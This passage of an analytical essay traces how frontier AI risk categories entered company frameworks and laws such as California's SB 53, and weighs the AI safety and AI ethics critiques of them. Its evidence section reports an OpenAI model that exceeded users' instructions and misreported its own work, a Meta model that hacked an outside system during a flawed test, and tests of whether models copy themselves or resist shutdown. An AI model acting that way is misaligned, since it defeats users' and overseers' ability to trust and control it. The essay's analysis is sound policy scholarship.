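Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied to large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. AI ethics researchers had made a similar argument. He then sought advice from a group of academics whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used the group's report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

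SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It doesn't include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. But the main dangers it covers are still weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the figure of 50 deaths in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes from the law's definition of catastrophe. The law kept the community's list of risks but left out many of the measures the community wanted developers to take. Anthropic supported the law, which required little that the company wasn't already doing.

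The process in New York was similar. Alex Bores's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with stricter duties than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. Industry pressure explains the weaker duties better than it explains the choice of risk categories, since companies had already published frameworks with similar categories.

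Neither law treats discrimination as a frontier risk, but California has separate rules on discrimination by automated hiring tools, which took effect in October 2025. The same month, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU's AI Act also has separate rules for AI in hiring. The companies' rules for everyday harms seldom have comparable force. For governments, the critique that everyday harms were left out can apply only to frontier law, not to the law as a whole.

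### From safety to security

In 2025 and 2026 governments made several choices that the community neither led nor controlled. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. His replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It used "bias" to mean political bias in the models, whereas Biden's order had used the word mainly for unfair treatment of people.

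On 14 February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team to work with the interior ministry on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The team doesn't fit the usual account of the safety agenda because these crimes already harm individuals. The ministry's responsibility for fighting them explains their inclusion better than any theory of existential risk does.

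The American government narrowed its focus further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order on advanced AI that Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs officials to use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The departments of defence, the treasury, homeland security and commerce are among those involved, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

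Three months later, the same administration was campaigning against effective altruism. This allows something close to the comparison Haas recommended. The administration kept cyberattacks on the list, and had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The new test did not include loss of control, one of the three examples in Biden's definition. The comparison is imperfect because models had become much better at hacking by 2026, so any government would have paid more attention to cyberattacks.

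The American and Chinese governments had both endorsed human control of AI before Trump returned to office. Since 2012 the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has required designs that let commanders exercise human judgement over the use of force. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control.

In arms control, "human control" means that people decide when to use weapons, so such statements are not necessarily a victory for those who fear that AI will escape human control. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A commander who lets software choose targets has given up control in this sense, even if the software works perfectly. ARC Evals was testing for a different loss of control, in which a model copies itself or resists shutdown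 against its developer's wishes. The phrase "human control" is a boundary object in Wang's sense because both governments can support it without agreeing on which danger they mean.

### Security officials, companies and the community

Security interests are enough to explain why governments chose to address the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. These risks appeared in texts by governments that welcomed the community's advice and by one that treated the community as an enemy, and states had their own treaties and agencies to deal with them. The community may have led governments to start testing AI models for such dangers sooner, but it probably did not determine whether they would.

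The community had much more influence on how governments treated loss of control. The Seoul statement used the community's term, and the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill that preceded California's law. Security officials had reasons to want controllable systems, but little in their earlier work would have led them to ask whether a chatbot could copy itself.

Companies had most influence over what the rules required. At Seoul they kept the power to set their own thresholds, and the EU's chairs used their frameworks as a model. They also had the clearest interest in keeping discrimination off the EU's required list, since listing it could have created duties for products they already sold. The letter from civil-society groups is good evidence of the chairs' reasoning but weaker evidence of lobbying, because the groups inferred the pressure from outside.

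Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety's political and financial influence drew governments' attention away from harms that already affect the public. The Bletchley summit partly supports this, because officials there treated catastrophe as the urgent subject and referred bias to other forums. But the sharpest changes came in early 2025, from politicians who had their own objections to bias work. The community may have made those changes easier by treating bias as a separate subject, since Kyle could drop it without affecting the institute's tests for biological weapons.

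Putting both kinds of risk in one list might not have kept bias on it either. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion to be removed from NIST's main guide to AI risk.

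## What the origin of the categories says about their soundness

Suppose one small community had chosen every risk category in the companies' frameworks. Critics would say that this discredits the categories, but that charge could concern any of four questions:

1. Are the hazards real?
2. Is the list of hazards complete?
3. Are the hazards in the right order of priority?
4. Did the people who chose them have the standing to choose?

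A self-appointed committee could list only real dangers but still miss others, rank the dangers badly, and have no right to rank them for everyone else. The committee's membership is weak evidence about whether its dangers are real, stronger evidence about whether its list is complete and well ordered, and the strongest evidence about whether it had the right to choose.

### The genetic fallacy and the debunking argument

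The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is no reason to doubt the structure, which chemists accept because experiments support it. Similarly, even if Gebru and Torres are right that the pursuit of AGI has roots in eugenics, we still wouldn't know whether a model can escape its developer's control. Price recommends that institutions ignore attacks on the character and motives of people who warn of a danger, unless the attacks bear on "the credibility of the advice".

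That exception allows a better argument. Most people can't check claims about advanced AI themselves, so they rely partly on what others believe. A debunking argument is an attempt to show that people would have held a belief whether or not it was true. If it succeeds, the fact that people hold the belief is weak evidence that it is true.

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and then learn that a group of researchers believes in it. If the group had a 90% chance of believing in a real danger and a 10% chance of believing in an imaginary one, your estimate should rise to about 32%. If the second chance were 80% instead, your estimate should rise only to about 5.6%. It still shouldn't fall below 5%, because finding that the group would probably believe in an imaginary danger weakens a reason to believe in this one without adding a reason to disbelieve in it.

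AI safety is partly open to this argument. Funders chose people who already shared their concerns, and career advisers looked for dedication to the cause. Researchers who joined the field because they feared AI are much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than the same number who began with no opinion and came to fear it. But some well-known people from outside the community, such as Geoffrey Hinton, changed their minds. Bristow and colleagues also report the reply that preventing catastrophes is worthwhile regardless of what else the people who first worried about them believed.

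The same argument applies to the critics. AI ethics grew partly out of critical theory and research on algorithmic bias, so a researcher trained in the field would expect a new AI system to discriminate even before anyone had tested it. That expectation is much weaker evidence than an audit that could have found no discrimination. Trump's officials had political reasons to call an AI takeover a hoax whether or not it was one. In each case, the remedy is to look for evidence that others can check and that could have gone against the people who collected it.

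### Evidence that doesn't depend on who named the hazard

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer verify who sent a message. HAWK's designers had built it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million.

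The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the standards process on 29 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement. Because the designers had good reason to look for a mistake and didn't find one, it matters little here that Anthropic has an interest in making its models look powerful, or that critics count the company as part of the community.

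Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes two cryptographers who warn against exaggerated claims about AI replacing scientists. Leo Ducas helped design HAWK, and Daan van Gent had studied possible attacks on it. Van Gent said he and a colleague had already come within one modest step of the attack. A person working without the model reached similar results later that week. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, and its larger versions remain impractical to break. But the researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, so the episode is good evidence that AI can help people do specialised work outside their own field, which is what misuse uplift means. This researcher was far from a novice, though, having a background in theoretical computer science.

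Evidence about autonomy comes from a model that OpenAI decided not to release. In September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and inaccurately describe what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

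Withdrawing a model weeks before its launch costs money and helps competitors, so OpenAI is unlikely to have done it to make the model sound impressive, a motive critics sometimes suspect when companies advertise their products' dangers. But the findings are OpenAI's own, and they concern a model that oversteps its task and misreports its work. Any business using the model would object to that behavior, which is much less serious than copying itself to another computer or resisting shutdown.

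Meta provides a more independent example, since few people would place it inside the community. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in early August that a model under development had hacked an outside company's system. An independent testing firm had set up the test wrongly, which let the model reach the internet. The incident shows that a model can do damage outside its test environment without anyone telling it to leave, though it doesn't show that the model wanted to escape.

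The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, was the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex work in a real laboratory. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed a sequence of tasks that models part of a procedure for building a virus from its genetic code. Access to AI did not improve completion, but the researchers note that few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect. Participants with AI did get further through the procedures, although the researchers treated that analysis as exploratory.

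Novices did much better with AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score was 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without.

The two results are compatible, because answering questions about a virus doesn't require steady hands or experience of failed experiments. Together they suggest that AI gave novices knowledge but, by mid-2025, had not clearly given them the practical ability to use it. Models have improved much since then, so the null result is weak evidence about current ones. It is better evidence that researchers can test this category fairly, because the trial could have confirmed the fear that AI helps novices do laboratory work and, on its main measure,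 did not.

Nobody can run such a trial on extinction. Experiments can show that models hack other systems or misreport their work, but inferring a risk of extinction from those results requires assumptions about systems that don't yet exist. The debunking argument is strongest against estimates of extinction risk because they rely more on judgement than estimates of the other hazards do.

### Which harms a group notices

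The list of hazards may be incomplete even if every hazard on it is real. Standpoint theory, which the political theorist Nancy Hartsock and other feminist scholars developed in the 1970s and 1980s, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. People with little power often understand an institution's faults better than those who run it, because they live with the consequences. In most versions of the theory, people gain this understanding by comparing their experiences and working out what causes them, rather than having it automatically.

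The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-detection software detected her face only when she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini's experience suggested what to test, and the measurements gave people who hadn't shared it a reason to believe the result.

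According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics researchers apply this reasoning to AI safety. They argue that members of an elite are unlikely to suffer from AI unless nearly everyone else does too, so they notice catastrophes and overlook harms to minorities. This may be true of some people, but it doesn't explain why the frameworks omit discrimination and surveillance, because members of the community had already written about surveillance and OpenAI had tested for bias.

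Standpoint theory is more useful for finding harms that researchers have studied too little. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes a Stanford workshop that brought together researchers from both fields. One speaker pointed out that studies of AI's environmental impact usually cover the carbon emissions from running the systems but leave out the energy and water needed to make the hardware. Another used simulations of possible futures to find risks that people usually underestimate, such as harms that compound for marginalised groups. A group of AI engineers in California might overlook such problems without any ill will toward the people affected.

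The people who build a machine also have a standpoint. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers who had worked on its booster rockets argued for hours against a launch in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. Price notes that NASA's managers claimed to aim for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Rejected job applicants may be the first to notice that a hiring model is unfair, but employees of AI companies are better placed to notice that an unreleased model hides its mistakes.

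AI ethics also has a social base, mostly in universities, which could produce its own blind spots. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people in the field dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" and did not seriously consider whether the models might become the basis of autonomous agents. Studying discrimination also does not ensure that researchers attend to the people who suffer from it. Silva and Oduro found that fewer than 2% of ethics papers named Black communities.

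### Should "safety" cover every harm?

Defining AI safety more widely could make the list more complete. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, a view they call the Safety Conception. They compare it with two narrower views, the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

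They use conceptual engineering, which asks what a concept is for and which version would serve that purpose best. They don't claim that most people already use the word in the wide sense. They think the concept of AI safety should serve two purposes, explaining why the field's central research belongs together and helping to reduce harm.

On the first purpose, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception leaves out much of what safety researchers do. Work on making models robust or interpretable deals with existing systems and has no special connection with extinction. The causes of different harms also overlap. A language model may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power.

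On the second purpose, they compare a research community that follows the Safety Conception with one that follows the Catastrophic Conception. The first funds whatever promises to reduce the most harm and consults whoever knows most about it. The second automatically gives lower priority to everyday harms, even when work on them would do more good. It may also judge research by its introduction, so that if two papers report similar experiments on a current model, only the one that mentions future catastrophes counts as safety research. People who already accept the community's concerns are the most likely to mention such catastrophes.

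One objection to wider boundaries is that they would draw effort away from preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduces more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't reduce more harm, but they give little argument for this.

They therefore recommend that companies not have separate ethics and safety teams, that the same conferences publish both kinds of research, and that funders support projects that don't mention catastrophe.

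The comparison between communities makes their case look easier to make than it is. A community that always chose the most useful research would, almost by definition, reduce more harm than one that restricted its choices. But researchers don't know in advance which work will prove most useful, and they may learn more by specialising, much as cardiologists specialise within a hospital that treats all kinds of illness.

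Others worry that if "safety" covers every harm, the word is not much use for dealing with any of them. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take this worry seriously without deciding for or against a wider definition. "Concept creep" is a psychologist's term for how words about harm gradually come to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. "Bullying", for example, once referred to repeated aggression among children and now also covers adults who exclude a colleague.

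Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. It usually defines a safe system as one without unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that by this standard, both systemic injustice and existential risk are additions to the meaning of safety. Neither side can therefore accuse the other of taking over a word that had always been its own. Fearnley and Habli's claim about existential risk is a little too strong, however. Existential risk includes the loss of humanity's freedom and potential, which safety engineers didn't study, but it also includes everyone's death, and safety engineers have always worked to prevent deaths.

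They see benefits in the expansion, which encourages developers to consider how different harms interact and to state which harms they have dealt with and for whom. But if every problem is a safety problem, the word "safety" may become useless in practice, because different harms need different tests and a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. Each side also warns of "safety-washing". Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition lets companies talk about distant catastrophes while they resist effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli cite the opposite concern, that a vague definition lets companies present ordinary model improvements as safety improvements.

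Keeping the research field wide and the documents specific can address both concerns. A list of dangers that developers can test for before release may be complete for that purpose even though it leaves out bias in hiring. It becomes misleading if companies or governments treat it as a list of everything that matters about AI.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even with a good list, someone has to decide how much evidence of a danger is enough for a company to act, and that decision involves values as well as facts. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. People who accept or reject a claim on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and wrongly accepting it may have very different consequences from wrongly rejecting it. In a passage that Price quotes, the philosopher Heather Douglas compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it rarely misses a heart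 attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it rarely convicts an innocent one.

Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting is better on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act once the chance exceeds 1%, compared with 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Two people who agree on all the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to release a model because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

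AI companies act on some dangers before they have proof, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. With discrimination, a rejected applicant usually has to produce evidence after the harm has happened. This difference is easy to defend if a cyberattack would be far worse than an unfair rejection, but harder to defend if a biased model turns away thousands of people before anyone can prove the bias.

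One objection is that testers could report probabilities and let elected officials choose the threshold. That would help, but testers would still have to judge how long to test, which failures to count and when an estimate is good enough to report. Douglas considers and rejects the idea of excusing scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors.

This problem isn't limited to AI safety. The four-fifths rule that American regulators use in hiring also depends on a judgement about how much inequality is tolerable before an employer must explain it. Fearnley and Habli point out that even established industries have no universal standard of acceptable risk. Facts about the danger limit which thresholds are reasonable, so the choice needn't be arbitrary, but expertise in biology or computer science can't settle it alone.

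### The distraction argument

Many critics accept that catastrophic risks are possible but deny that they should come first. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues. They also argued that this talk helps technology companies, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

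The argument depends on the claims that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from everyday harms and that everyday harms deserve it more. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such a trade-off in individual readers, but legislators with time for only one AI bill do have to choose. If there is a trade-off, attention to everyday harms also takes attention away from catastrophe. Some people in AI safety make this complaint, comparing a narrow focus on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

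Price defends concern about catastrophe against the *Nature* editorial. He argues that governments can deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions about today's AI may limit what people can do about tomorrow's. He also objects that the editors, without comparable expertise on their side, questioned the motives of scientists who had warned of the danger. Because wrongly ignoring an existential risk would do so much harm, people who want to set it aside need to be extremely confident that they're right.

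A common objection, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that this reasoning would let anyone demand attention by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster, however unlikely. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But critics doubt those probabilities, so the answer works only if the people who estimate them are reliable. Many AI researchers outside the community also give estimates of several percent, which lends the answer some support, although these researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

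Some people think talk of extinction is useful because it attracts money and talent. Kasirzadeh replies in Tech Policy Press that it becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or weakens public trust. She suggests that visible progress on present problems could instead help sustain support for work on existential risk.

### How the order changes with the assumptions

Effective altruists often settle priorities by expected value, which multiplies the benefit of each possible outcome by its probability. The following example uses invented numbers. One programme reduces everyday harms, and its benefits are as valuable as preventing 10,000 deaths. Another costs the same and removes one ten-thousandth of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. About 8 billion people are alive, and suppose that a trillion more will live if humanity survives. If *p* is the chance of extinction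 and *w* is the weight given to each future person compared with a living one, the expected benefit of the extinction programme, in lives, is:

*p* × 0.0001 × (8 billion + *w* × 1 trillion)

| Chance of extinction | Future people don't count | Each counts for 1% of a living person | Each counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | 90,000 | 5,040,000 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1,800 | 100,800 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.08 | 0.18 | 10 |

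The extinction programme comes first wherever the figure is above 10,000. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would choose it even if they gave future people no weight, so that conclusion doesn't require longtermism. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would choose it only if they counted each future person as more than about 9% of a living one. At one in 10 million, which Price offers as a rough upper bound on acceptable risk, the everyday programme comes first in every column, so a danger can be serious enough to study without being the best use of the next dollar.

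Other assumptions matter just as much. If the extinction programme removed one hundred-thousandth of the risk, its benefit at 5% would fall from 40,000 lives to 4,000 when future people don't count, and the ranking would reverse. Nobody has measured how much of the risk any such programme removes. The 10,000 deaths used for comparison are no more certain, because someone had to decide how many unfair rejections or invasions of privacy are as bad as one death.

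The calculation also gives a benefit the same value whoever receives it. Bristow and colleagues describe AI ethics as closer to egalitarian views, or to prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to people who are worse off. If harms to people who are already heavily burdened counted five times as much, the everyday programme would be worth 50,000 lives. It would then rank first even at a 5% risk, as long as future people don't count.

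The community's narrowness is therefore a better objection to its ranking of hazards than to its list of them. Its members are likely to agree about several of these inputs, though nobody can measure some of them and others are value judgments. If they make similar choices, they may mistake their agreement for a result of the calculation. A group of AI ethics researchers with similar views about equality could make the same mistake and reach the opposite ranking.

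### Who was entitled to choose

Even if a company chose the right hazards in the right order, people could still object that nobody had authorised it to decide for them. A wider definition of safety doesn't answer this objection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves place many questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety, because such questions aren't naturally about reducing harm.

Virologists are qualified to judge which laboratory tasks bring someone closer to a dangerous virus, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how many deaths count as severe or whether discrimination can be grounds for withholding a model. Under the frameworks, the company that sells a model also tests it and chooses the threshold. That conflict of interest would exist even if effective altruism had no influence on the company's employees.

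Later decisions can give a list of risks the authority it lacked at first. When California's elected legislators passed SB 53, they agreed that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were dangers that developers must address, whoever had first proposed them. In Europe, elected legislators wrote fundamental rights into the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, but the unelected chairs of the code of practice then moved discrimination off the list of risks that companies always had to assess. The complaint that the chairs lacked the standing to make that change is strong, even if they had good practical reasons for it.

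AI ethics researchers have no electoral mandate either. Someone who studies harm to a marginalised group may know a lot about it, but the group hasn't chosen that person to speak for it. Asking people directly is better, but Bristow and colleagues note that disadvantaged people sometimes learn to expect less than they should, so their answers may understate what would be good for them.

Researchers at AI companies have tried asking outsiders. At the Stanford workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described how members of the public had helped write principles for training a model. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the resulting model did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on principles written by researchers. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind used focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States to draw up rules for how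 a model should behave. In both projects, the researchers gave outsiders a say in a model's behaviour but didn't ask them which dangers should stop its release.
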